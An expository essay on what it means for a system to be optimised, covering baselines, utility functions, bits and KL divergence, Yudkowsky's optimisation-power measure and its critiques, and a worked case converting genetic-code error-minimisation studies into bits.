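# Optimisation as a concept: what it means for a system to be optimised, and why optimised systems do better

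## Optimised, optimal and optimising: the basic notions

Optimisation means making something better by some standard or, in the stricter mathematical sense, finding the best of the available alternatives. Engineers optimise wings, firms optimise prices, and biologists use the word for what natural selection does to organisms. Martins and Ning point out in *Engineering Design Optimization* that people often say "optimization" when they only mean improvement. Much of the theory depends on the difference between that loose sense and the exact one.

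The mathematics of finding a best alternative is long established, but the meaning of "optimisation" as applied to any system (an organism, a program, a team of builders) is much less settled. Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky published two essays on the question in 2008 and Alex Flint published another in 2020. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of goal-directed systems, there is still no accepted formal definition, and people mostly feel that they know an optimising system when they see one.

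### A delivery round

A van, for example, has to deliver five parcels and return to its depot. There are 120 possible orders for the five stops. The office lists them in the order in which customers booked, which gives a round of 58 kilometres. A dispatcher swaps two stops, measures the new round, and keeps the change if the round is shorter. After repeating this for ten minutes, she has a round of 41 kilometres. If she had measured all 120 orders, she would have found one of 38 kilometres.

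The 41-kilometre round is optimised, and the 38-kilometre round is optimal, since no other order is shorter. Swapping and measuring is the optimising process, and the dispatcher is the optimiser. A round can be optimal without having been optimised, as it would be if a driver shuffled the parcels and hit on the 38-kilometre round by luck. Whether something is optimal depends only on how it compares with its alternatives, but whether it is optimised also depends on how it came about.

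A process may also lack any obvious optimiser. If the firm sacks the dispatcher and drivers copy whichever colleague got home first, the rounds may well get shorter over the months with nobody in charge of shortening them. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's pages, allows for optimising systems with no optimiser at all, such as a ball rolling down a hill.

To call the round optimised is to say that something made it score higher on an objective than it would have otherwise. An objective is the quantity or ranking used to judge outcomes as better or worse; here, fewer kilometres is better. The claim also assumes a set of alternatives, the rounds that the van could have driven. What would have happened otherwise is usually specified by a baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold without the optimisation in question.

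A change that improves a system under one objective can make it worse under another. Suppose the 41-kilometre round runs through the town centre and takes two and a half hours, while the 58-kilometre one follows the ring road and takes two. By choosing the shorter round, the dispatcher saved 17 kilometres but added half an hour. Martins and Ning point out that a designer who minimises a vehicle's weight may end up with one that costs too much to build. Manufacturing cost might then have been the better objective, but it trades off against performance, and customers differ in how much performance they would give up for a lower cost.

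Whether something is "optimal" depends most on the set of alternatives. Suppose the dispatcher's round is 41 kilometres, the next shortest after the 38-kilometre round. If roadworks close a bridge on the 38-kilometre round, the dispatcher's round becomes optimal without changing. Including too many alternatives also causes problems. In Martins and Ning's example, an engineer who minimises the weight of a structure has to set a lower limit on its thickness, because otherwise the calculation will produce parts with negative thickness and therefore negative weight.

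The baseline is the easiest of these to overlook. It is what would have happened without the dispatcher, which may differ from the 58 kilometres on the printed list where the process started. If the regular driver, who knows the town, would have ignored the list and driven about 40 kilometres, the dispatcher did slightly worse than the baseline, however much she improved on her own starting point. In practice the driver would do 40 kilometres on some days and 50 on others, so the baseline is a distribution, not a single figure. This makes the definition somewhat ambiguous, since "higher than the baseline would" could mean higher than its average or higher than most of what it would produce. The formal measures of optimisation resolve this ambiguity in different ways.

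Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. He imagines space probes landing on a planet whose surface the senders cannot see. The probes roll a long way from where they landed and gather in clusters, because the planet is covered in craters. This is remarkable to someone who expects probes to stay roughly where they land, but anyone who knew about the craters would have expected it. Altair accepts that there is therefore not always a clear, objective way to measure optimisation. This seems less damaging than it may sound, since speed is also relative to a frame of reference and we still accept that things move. But a claim that a system is optimised is incomplete unless it specifies an objective and a baseline.

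### The textbook problem and the house

Mathematicians look for the optimal rather than the merely optimised, so they need no baseline. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines the standard problem as minimising a function f₀(x) subject to constraints of the form fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hᵢ(x) = 0. Here x is whatever one is free to choose and f₀ is the objective function. A choice of x that meets every constraint is feasible, and all such choices make up the feasible set. The optimal value p* is the greatest lower bound of f₀ over that set, and a feasible x is optimal if f₀(x) = p*. There may be several such points. Minimising is a convention, since one can maximise a quantity by minimising its negative.

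There may also be no optimal point. In a textbook appendix on optimization problems, Palomar gives the example of minimising 1/x for positive x. The optimal value is 0, but no x attains it, because a larger x always gives a lower value. One can keep optimising, from x = 1 to 10 to 1,000, without ever reaching an optimal point. Another of Palomar's functions, x³ − 3x, has a local optimum at x = 1, where its value is lower than at any nearby point, although the function falls without limit as x goes far below zero. Practical methods often stop at such points. Martins and Ning describe a rigorous design algorithm as one that finishes when no design "close by" is better, which is also roughly where the dispatcher stopped.

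All of this assumes that somebody has written down a function and a feasible set. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) asks what a program that solves such a problem has in common with a team of people building a house. His program computes the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², written as a line of code, over the whole number line. It starts from the guess x = 1, calculates the function's slope there, which is −4, and takes a small step downhill to 1.004. It repeats this process, and the guess approaches 1.41421.

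The building site has a blueprint, but no function that scores every possible arrangement of bricks and timber, and nobody searches through those arrangements. Still, a finished house is a very unusual arrangement of bricks and timber, and it exists because of the builders. Flint also gives an intermediate case, a nail factory that an engineer rates by its output of nails relative to the cost of its inputs. His answer to the question is that the program and the building site both tend towards a small set of target states from many starting states, despite disturbance. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser far more narrowly, as a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Altair quotes this definition but sets it aside. The square-root program arguably meets it, but the building site as a whole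 does not, at least not in any obvious way.

### Rankings and utilities

For many purposes, an objective can be a preference ordering instead of a number. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse without specifying how much better one is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two usual conditions for such an ordering. Completeness requires that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

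The well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who will trade A for B and B for C, and then pays a little to trade C for A, ends up where they began with less money, and could repeat the cycle. Completeness is more doubtful, since it is not clear that everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Altair still needs it, because without it one could not always tell whether a process had got above a given state. He measures the probes in the craters against the ordering "lower is better", which no mind has to hold as a preference.

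Any numbers that rise in the right order can represent a ranking. This freedom causes a problem when outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. The first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only the order, the top outcome can be relabelled from 5 to 10 without changing anything about the outcomes themselves. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

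A utility function removes most of this freedom by assigning numbers whose differences matter as well as their order. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and it uses gambles to set the numbers. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

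The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the new numbers would follow from the old by the rule u′ = 4u + 1. Any rule of the form u′ = au + b works equally well if a is greater than zero. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the new expected utility is a times the old one plus b. The gambles therefore stay in the same order, and the traveller makes the same choices. Utilities are thus fixed only up to a positive scale and a shift, much as temperatures are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

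Rescaling and shifting a utility function preserves the ratios between differences in utility. Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent for whom no ice cream is worth 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. Those figures mean only that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the size of the step from nothing to vanilla. Ratios between the utilities themselves can change. Bangkok has three quarters of Cardiff's utility on one scale and four fifths on the other, so a claim that one outcome has "twice the utility" of another means nothing by itself. Any measure of optimisation based on utilities must give the same result after they are rescaled and shifted, or it partly measures somebody's choice of scale.

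### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

A baseline is a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Theorists have used units from information theory to measure how far an outcome, or a pattern of outcomes, departs from a baseline.

The unit is the bit, which Stone (2018) explains in *Information Theory* with the example of a traveller who does not know the way. At each fork, an instruction to go left or right gives her one bit if both roads were equally likely to be right. Three forks lead to eight destinations, so picking one takes three bits. Three is the base-two logarithm of 8, the power to which 2 must be raised to give 8. Naming one of the van's 120 rounds therefore takes about 6.9 bits, the base-two logarithm of 120.

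When outcomes are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, called its surprisal. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time yields 0.15 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails. The logarithm makes the bits of independent events add. If one event has probability 1/4 (2 bits) and an independent event has probability 1/8 (3 bits), both occur with probability 1/32 (5 bits). Scarlett (2022), in *Information Measures*, lists this additivity with a few other modest requirements, such as that a certain event carries no information, and states that only a logarithm meets them all.

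Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is. For a fair coin it is 1 bit. For the 90/10 coin it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits when calculated with unrounded values. Stone suggests picturing entropy as a die. Since 2 to the power 0.469 is 1.38, the biased coin is about as uncertain as a die with 1.38 sides.

KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log₂(P/Q) over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under P. If P is the 90/10 coin and Q is the fair one, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.531 bits. Because Q is uniform, this equals the entropy of Q minus the entropy of P, which is 1 − 0.469. Scarlett explains that someone who compresses a record of the biased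 coin's tosses with a method designed for a fair coin wastes that many bits per toss on average. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense because it can change when P and Q are swapped. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.737 bits.

None of these quantities depends on which outcomes are better or worse. Scarlett says explicitly that information in this sense depends only on probability, not on importance. Suppose that without a dispatcher all 120 rounds are equally likely. A dispatcher who always sends the van on one particular shortest round moves the distribution by 6.9 bits, and so does a saboteur who always sends it on one particular longest round. Bits can measure how much someone changed what would have happened, but the ranking of outcomes has to come from elsewhere.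 Optimisation power, the best-known measure in this literature, combines probability with a ranking by taking the negative base-two logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

### Two questions

A definition of what makes something optimised, or an optimiser, can easily be too broad. As Dovetail observes, one can take whatever a system ended up doing and declare that this exact outcome was its target all along, which makes everything an optimiser. Dovetail does not think this problem is serious, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

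The other question is whether optimised systems do better by definition or for reasons that could fail to hold. The essay *Robust Constraint* questions a definition circulating on LessWrong, which describes optimisation as a process that "systematically comes up with solutions that are better than the solution used before". Under that definition, no evidence is needed that optimisation improves things. Yet the firm that hired the dispatcher presumably knew that the hire might not improve anything.

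## Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation needs only a preference ordering and a baseline. He described it in September 2008 in *Optimization* and developed it the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power*. For a system that brings about outcome x, the optimisation power in bits is:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

When the baseline makes all outcomes equally likely, the probability P is the number of outcomes at least as good as x divided by the total number of outcomes. If one outcome in a million is at least as good as x, x scores about 20 bits, and each further bit halves that share. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when P is extremely small. Yudkowsky remarks, for example, that one would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

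If the roads run both ways, the delivery van can drive the shortest round in either direction, so two of the 120 equally likely rounds are 38 kilometres long. Suppose two more, including the dispatcher's, are 41 kilometres and the rest are longer. A round's score counts every round at least as good, including ties, so the optimal round scores log₂(120/2), or 5.9 bits, and the dispatcher's scores log₂(120/4), or 4.9. A saboteur who picks the longest round scores zero because every round is at least as good as his, whereas he scored 6.9 bits on KL divergence, which ignores the ranking.

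Stuart Armstrong, another writer on LessWrong, uses an example with eight equally likely states. A system that achieves the best state has hit one eighth of the space, so it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The second-best state scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, the third-best 1.42 bits, and the fourth-best log₂(8/4) = 1 bit. The fifth to eighth score 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits.

These scores add up to about 8.7 bits, so someone who picks a state at random scores about 1.09 bits on average. The average is above zero because no outcome can score below zero to offset the positive scores. As the number of equally likely states grows, the average for a random pick rises towards a limit of about 1.44 bits. The chance of reaching k bits or more without any optimisation is at most one in 2ᵏ. A single score of 1 or 2 bits is therefore weak evidence that anything was optimised, while a score of 20 bits would be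 hard to attribute to luck.

The bits of independent events add, so a system that scores 2 bits on one task and 3 on an unrelated one scores 5 on the two together. This is exact only if "at least as good" means at least as good on each task separately. If only the total matters, and each task has eight states worth 0 to 7 points, a system that gets 6 points on one task and 7 on the other has 13. Three of the 64 combinations reach 13 or more, so the system scores log₂(64/3), or 4.4 bits. Adding scores task by task also adds the bits earned by luck. Random picks on a hundred of these eight-state tasks total about 109 bits on average, so a large total means little without the number of tasks.

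Yudkowsky relates the measure to entropy with the example of a switch, whose setting nobody knows, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not about the photon, so the world can get better by their preferences even though total physical entropy does not fall. Yudkowsky argues that people could never optimise anything if they cared as much about every photon as about the switch.

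### Whether a goal shortens the description

The calculation takes the preference ordering as given, which leaves it open to abuse. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. If the ordering ranks this exact sequence first, the outcome scores 30 bits, about as much as a one-in-a-billion success. Dovetail described this trick of declaring afterwards that whatever happened was the target.

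To rule out the claim that a system wanted whatever happened, Yudkowsky uses a condition from the Minimum Message Length version of Occam's razor, which favours the hypothesis that makes the combined statement of hypothesis and data shortest. A statement of what a system wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what happens by more than the statement's own length. With the coin it saves nothing, because naming the sequence that the coin supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the 30 tosses. *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) applies the same reasoning to lotteries. The hypothesis that a lottery wanted six particular numbers to win on 28 October 2008 is so complicated that it should start with a very low probability.

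Yudkowsky requires that describing a system as an optimiser give a shorter description, and also that no better description do without optimisation. For example, "the coin wants to land heads" briefly describes a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads every time, but "the coin always comes up heads" is just as brief and involves no wanting. Yudkowsky expects descriptions that mention optimisation to be better when disturbances make a system's intermediate steps too hard to predict in detail, but one can still predict the final outcome within a narrow range.

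In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend's house were elsewhere in the city and all the turns were different. With ten junctions and three equally likely choices at each, it would take nearly 16 bits to describe the route, but hardly any to describe where it ends. To predict the ending, he only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan well enough and knows the city.

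One reader objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole, so by the same reasoning gravity would be intelligent. Another reader replied that a model of each bounce is enough to predict where the ball will finish. But probabilities for each move by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would not be enough to predict that he will beat a weaker player. One also has to know that he is trying to win.

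Another comment on *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether the airport case is remarkable. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room for as long as the thermostat works, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison seems fair, and it suggests that some very simple devices meet Yudkowsky's condition. Yudkowsky accepts that the condition depends on what the observer can work out, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict human brains as if they were machinery, without needing to think of people as wanting anything.

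Observers often do not know what a system is optimising for. Yudkowsky says they use some of their evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to work out its target and some to estimate its power. These conclusions must then let them predict more than the evidence they used to reach them. In *Optimization* he imagines finding alien machinery with cables made of a flexible superconductor that works at high temperatures. An observer could recognise that the cables carry electricity extremely well without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

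However, measuring optimisation still requires some guess about the target. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of someone who ends up with a pineapple pizza, which is a success if they wanted pineapple but a failure if they wanted pepperoni. A prediction, by contrast, can be checked against what happens without knowing what the predictor wanted.

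Yudkowsky also claims that a high score is strong evidence of an optimiser, since such an outcome would be very surprising without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought that this repeated a common mistake about p-values. The score gives the probability of doing at least this well without an optimiser, but weighing the evidence requires comparing the probability of the actual outcome with and without one. If any optimiser that might have been at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right about this. The description-length condition partly fixes the problem, because it requires stating how powerful the supposed optimiser is, and a wrong statement makes the outcomes take longer to describe.

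### Power and intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is narrower than optimisation power. When the economist Robin Hanson remarked that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. Another reader objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Optimization* that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent. "Cross-domain" also excludes narrow feats. Yudkowsky finds human intelligence and natural selection more interesting than beavers building a dam, because they work across many domains.

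"Efficient" originally referred to dividing the bits by the resources used. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer could build, but it needed billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards.

Yudkowsky soon admitted, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, that dividing bits by resources was naive. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second mind is probably much better designed. An 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, so doubling the resources would hardly account for the difference. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs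 of minds have no ranking.

In the same essay, he explains why he counts rare outcomes instead of averaging utilities. Utilities have no fixed scale, so they can't be used to judge which of two minds with different goals is more capable. An outcome worth 80 units might also be so common that finding one would be no great achievement.

### Padding the space of outcomes

Adding bad outcomes that the system would never choose raises its score, because the score depends on the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Armstrong imagines a program that has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer handles up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs, and the program scores about 33 bits. If the printer handles twenty digits, the program still prints 0 but scores about 66 bits. Armstrong credits the point to Tim Tyler,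 who complained in the comments on *Optimization* that the number mostly reflects the size of the problem space and suggested calling it a "factor" instead of a "power".

In the same discussion Shane Legg, who had catalogued definitions of intelligence, objected that the size of a target does not show how hard it is to find. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, but a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Very simple programs on modest hardware could therefore get huge scores, though Legg did not think anyone would call them powerful minds.

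A commenter named Toby took this further in the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* by comparing two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though writing a song is much harder than outputting zeros, which takes a few lines of code.

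Yudkowsky replied that we should distinguish between difficulty, optimisation power and intelligence. He argued that the string of zeros looks easy to Toby because Toby immediately thinks of a short program that prints it and doesn't notice the work of inventing that program. If Toby could only submit random strings and learn whether they had passed, the string of zeros would be harder for him than the song. Another commenter answered that this changes the problem, and that the string of zeros would again be much easier if the tester scored each string by how close it came.

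Yudkowsky applied the same distinction to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Its programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the machine still had to steer each game to a win. He thought we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers.

A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gave a clearer example of the difficulty. One program is given x and z and has to find a y for which x + y = z, which is ordinary subtraction. Another is given a logical formula and has to find truth values for its variables that make the formula true, a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. If the two problems are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator that does the subtraction gets as many bits as a machine that could solve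 such formulas efficiently.

Separating power from difficulty is a reasonable answer to Legg and Toby, since a measure of what a system achieves need not show how hard it was to achieve. But it does not explain why printing the same 0 should score twice as high on a wider printer. The score doubles because the measure treats all outputs as equally likely, as though the printer would have produced a random twenty-digit number without the program. If a clerk would instead have typed a number below 1,000, with each equally likely, the program would score about 10 bits on either printer, because longer numbers would have zero baseline probability. Adding outputs that would never have occurred raises the count of possible outcomes, but it does not change the score if the baseline describes what would really have happened.

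Yudkowsky had reservations about replacing equal odds with another distribution. He wrote under *Optimization* that someone who does this brings their own intelligence into the problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he adds that people already do this when they judge how impressive something is. They treat obvious solutions as probable and give little credit for them, even if a chimpanzee could never have found them.

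### Cost, circumstances and the size of the gain

Tyler also objected that the measure doesn't account for how many trials a system needs, how long it takes or what it costs. With no limit on any of these, the highest score would usually go to exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. When he raised this again in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong replied that the score depends on the outcome achieved, so the resources used already affect it. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year and the AI is still searching when the year ends, it has achieved nothing and scores zero.

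Tyler agreed that his objection was largely ineffectual, but he insisted that somebody has to specify the limits, since exhaustive search gets a different score in ten minutes than in ten years. Armstrong proposed scoring a particular system, including its code, its hardware and the electricity available to it, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. This makes the measure well defined, but it no longer shows which of two algorithms is better. The number of trials needed to reach a given score is a separate matter and depends on the search method.

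Armstrong notes that when whole systems are scored, an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, because the king's orders change more of the world. He does not count this as a fault, since he wants to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it might be in other circumstances. His measure is therefore useful for predicting the king's effect on the kingdom, but it is a poor guide to how well someone would do in a different position.

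It can also be unclear where the system ends. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out. The two will have very different effects on the future, so the commenter asked whether the energy belongs to the optimiser, and how much of the universe must be included for the score to have a single value. Yudkowsky usually answers such questions by saying that he speaks of "optimization processes" because the work is often spread out. A nuclear power plant, for example, requires an economy and a history of science as well as a crew.

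A system's goal also limits its score. A system whose only goal is for a fair coin to land heads can score at most 1 bit, however capable it is, because the baseline probability of heads is already one half. A low score may therefore mean that the system is weak or that its goal is easy.

Armstrong also complains in *How to measure optimisation power* that the measure shows how hard a solution would be to find by chance, but not how good it is. He would not be frightened by an AI that found a solution taking ten thousand more bits than the best human solution if it was only slightly better.

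Some readers saw this as a virtue. They argued that if a solution is much harder to find but barely better, little improvement is possible in that direction. One of them supposed that solutions have values between 0 and 1 and that half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to get a solution worth at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This explains why many more bits can bring little extra benefit, but someone who cares about the benefit still has to measure it separately. Measures that use utilities try to do this.

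A ranking of outcomes does not settle choices between gambles, so Yudkowsky accepts in *Measuring Optimization Power* that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function. One could then measure the plan by the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. That share also depends on whose probabilities one uses. In *Optimization*, he warns that a mind with better information than the observer may look weaker than it is, and that the main sign of this would be results that keep exceeding the observer's expectations.

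### The world without the system

All these scores depend on what would have happened without the system, which may be difficult to specify even in principle. Armstrong points out that a complete description of the world includes whether the system exists in it. The eight states he calls equally likely are states of a world without the system, but the state that the system achieves belongs to a world that contains it. To compare them, one has to decide which differences to ignore, so that a state with the system can count as the same as a state without it. This is easy when the outcome is a printed number, but harder when the system has changed almost everything around it.

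In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski (2023) finds a related problem in the drive to the airport. In the natural baseline, the friend turns at random at each junction. If only one of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten turns reaches the airport in time, the drive scores nearly 16 bits. If the baseline is instead an ordinary driver who follows the signs and arrives in time on half of all trips, the same drive scores 1 bit.

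The passenger cannot use his own beliefs as the random baseline. He can't predict each turn, but he expects to arrive because he believes that his friend is trying to get there. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that his friend is pursuing a goal and keep his other beliefs unchanged. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", since one has to identify the agent's boundaries before one can forget it. He therefore regards Yudkowsky's measure as a way to check agents already found, not to find them.

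A commenter replied that people manage this kind of forgetting quite well. Someone who climbs a hill expecting natural forest and sees a grid of suburban houses can use the expected forest as a baseline. Someone judging a friend's competence can imagine what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that such comparisons are often meaningful, but he doubted that they could be put into a satisfying mathematical form without relying on something else to detect the agent. The hill example supports both views. The walker needed no agency detector, but only because the houses came as a surprise, whereas the passenger knew about his friend from the start.

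Demski's own proposal does not need the artificial baseline. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as optimising for an objective if she would copy his choice on learning it, were she pursuing that objective herself. For example, a passenger who wants to reach the airport would turn left here if he learned that his friend would. He can judge this using his actual beliefs, without having to forget anything.

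However, the answer is only yes or no, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives a number. To allow for degrees, Demski suggests that Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after learning Carol's. A commenter showed that this relation is not transitive, although Demski had expected it to be. Suppose that Alice has to guess how a coin landed. Bob and Carol have both seen it, but Bob reports it wrongly a quarter of the time and Carol one time in a hundred. Dave knows only whether Carol is wrong. Alice would follow Carol over Bob, and Bob over Dave, whose signal alone reveals nothing about the coin. But she would not always follow Carol over Dave, because in one case in a hundred she would learn from Dave that Carol is wrong.

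Another reader asked how Alice could recognise an agent weaker than herself, since she would not copy Bob's chess moves if she played better than he does. Demski suggested that she judge such agents from a more limited point of view, with less time or data than she has. Alice would then have to decide how limited to make it, which is again a choice of baseline.

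## A measured case: the genetic code against random codes

Since 1991 biologists have been calculating something very close to optimisation power, though they don't call it that. They take the genetic code that nearly all living things share, generate large numbers of random alternatives, and calculate what fraction would limit the damage from copying and reading errors better than the real one. That fraction can replace the probability in Yudkowsky's formula, so each result can be converted into bits. The formula also counts alternatives that do equally well, but this makes no noticeable difference to the scores below.

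### What the code does and what an error costs

A gene specifies a protein with a string of bases. The working copy that the cell reads has four kinds of base, U, C, A and G. The cell reads them three at a time, and each group of three is called a codon. Each of the 64 codons stands for either a stop signal or one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Most amino acids have several codons. Leucine has six, but tryptophan has only one.

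A cell can miscopy a base in a gene, or misread a codon while it builds a protein. The codon UUU stands for phenylalanine. If the third base changes to C, it still does, and the protein is unaffected. Changing the first base to C instead gives leucine, which is chemically similar, while changing the second gives serine, which is quite different, and the protein may fold wrongly. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin (2007), in *Evolution of the genetic code*, report that 69% of single-base changes in the third position leave the amino acid the same, compared with 4% in the first position and none in the second.

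Most studies score these errors by polar requirement, a laboratory measure of how readily an amino acid associates with water. Affinity for water matters because proteins fold largely by burying the parts that repel it. The score for an error is the squared difference between the polar requirements of the two amino acids. Phenylalanine has a polar requirement of 5.0, leucine 4.9 and serine 7.5, so replacing phenylalanine with leucine scores 0.01 and replacing it with serine scores 6.25. The score for a whole code is the average over all single-base changes, and lower is better.

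### Shuffling the amino acids

Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A Quantitative Measure of Error Minimization in the Genetic Code*, generated random codes by keeping the natural code's blocks of synonymous codons and its stop codons, and assigning the 20 amino acids to the blocks at random. This allows 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, different codes, so no code in the set can score more than 61 bits. Of 10,000 random codes, two did better than the natural one, which gives the natural code 12.3 bits. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, repeated the calculation with a million random codes, and 114 did better, which gives 13.1 bits.

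Haig and Hurst tried four properties of amino acids, and later work mostly used polar requirement because it gave the strongest result. Choosing the objective this way could make the code look better optimised than it is, but by at most 2 bits, because the chance that at least one of four measures reaches a given score by luck is at most four times the chance for a single measure.

Freeland and Hurst then changed the cost function. The bases come in two chemical shapes, A and G in one and C and U in the other, and swaps within a shape are more common than swaps between shapes. When they counted swaps within a shape three times as heavily, about one random code in 20,000 did better than the natural code (14.3 bits). When they added weights based on laboratory evidence that cells misread the second base of a codon least often and the third most often, only one code in a million did better (19.9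 bits). The cost function gave 2.63 for the natural code, 7.63 for the average random code and 2.61 for the single better code.

One success in a million trials gives an unreliable estimate, but Gilis, Massar and colleagues later got almost the same fraction with the same cost function and a much larger sample, in *Optimality of the genetic code with respect to protein stability* (2001). The weights are more doubtful. They rest largely on experiments with messages made of a single repeated codon, UUU, and Freeland and Hurst call them "rather crude".

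### Changing the cost function

Gilis and colleagues made two further changes. They replaced polar requirement with an estimate of how much each substitution would destabilise a protein, calculated by making every possible substitution in computer models of 141 proteins. They also gave more weight to errors that affect common amino acids. With the first change alone, 2.3 random codes in a million did better than the natural one (a score of 18.7 bits). With both changes, two in a billion did (28.9 bits).

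The extra bits come from a match between how common an amino acid is and how many codons it has. Leucine is the most common amino acid and has six codons, so many misreadings of a leucine codon still give leucine. Most shuffles put some common amino acid on a small block of codons, where nearly every misreading changes it. But Gilis and colleagues mention an older suggestion that leucine is common because it has six codons, since random mutations will then produce it more often. If so, the match doesn't make this code special, because almost any code would come to match its amino acids over time, and it would be wrong to score the alternatives with today's frequencies.

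They also warn that one can always construct an artificial cost function that the natural code minimises. One function in their results, apparently derived from the layout of the natural code, gives a score of 54 bits. This is like tossing a coin repeatedly and then defining whatever sequence came up as the target.

### Changing the alternatives

Gilis and colleagues also kept the cost function fixed and changed the set of alternatives. First they allowed swaps only between amino acids that cells make by related chemical pathways, which left about 207 million codes, all of which they tested. Then they allowed swaps only between amino acids with the same number of codons, which left about 523 million. The natural code scored 25.0 bits in the first set and 19.6 in the second, down from 28.9.

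The natural code was just as good in all three cases. Gilis and colleagues also calculated how close it came to the best code in each set, and got 97% for the full set, 98% for the pathway set and 97% for the last. In their abstract, they call the code "even more optimal" among the pathway codes, although its score in bits is lower there because the set is small. Only about six pathway codes beat the natural one, and even the best could score no more than 27.6 bits.

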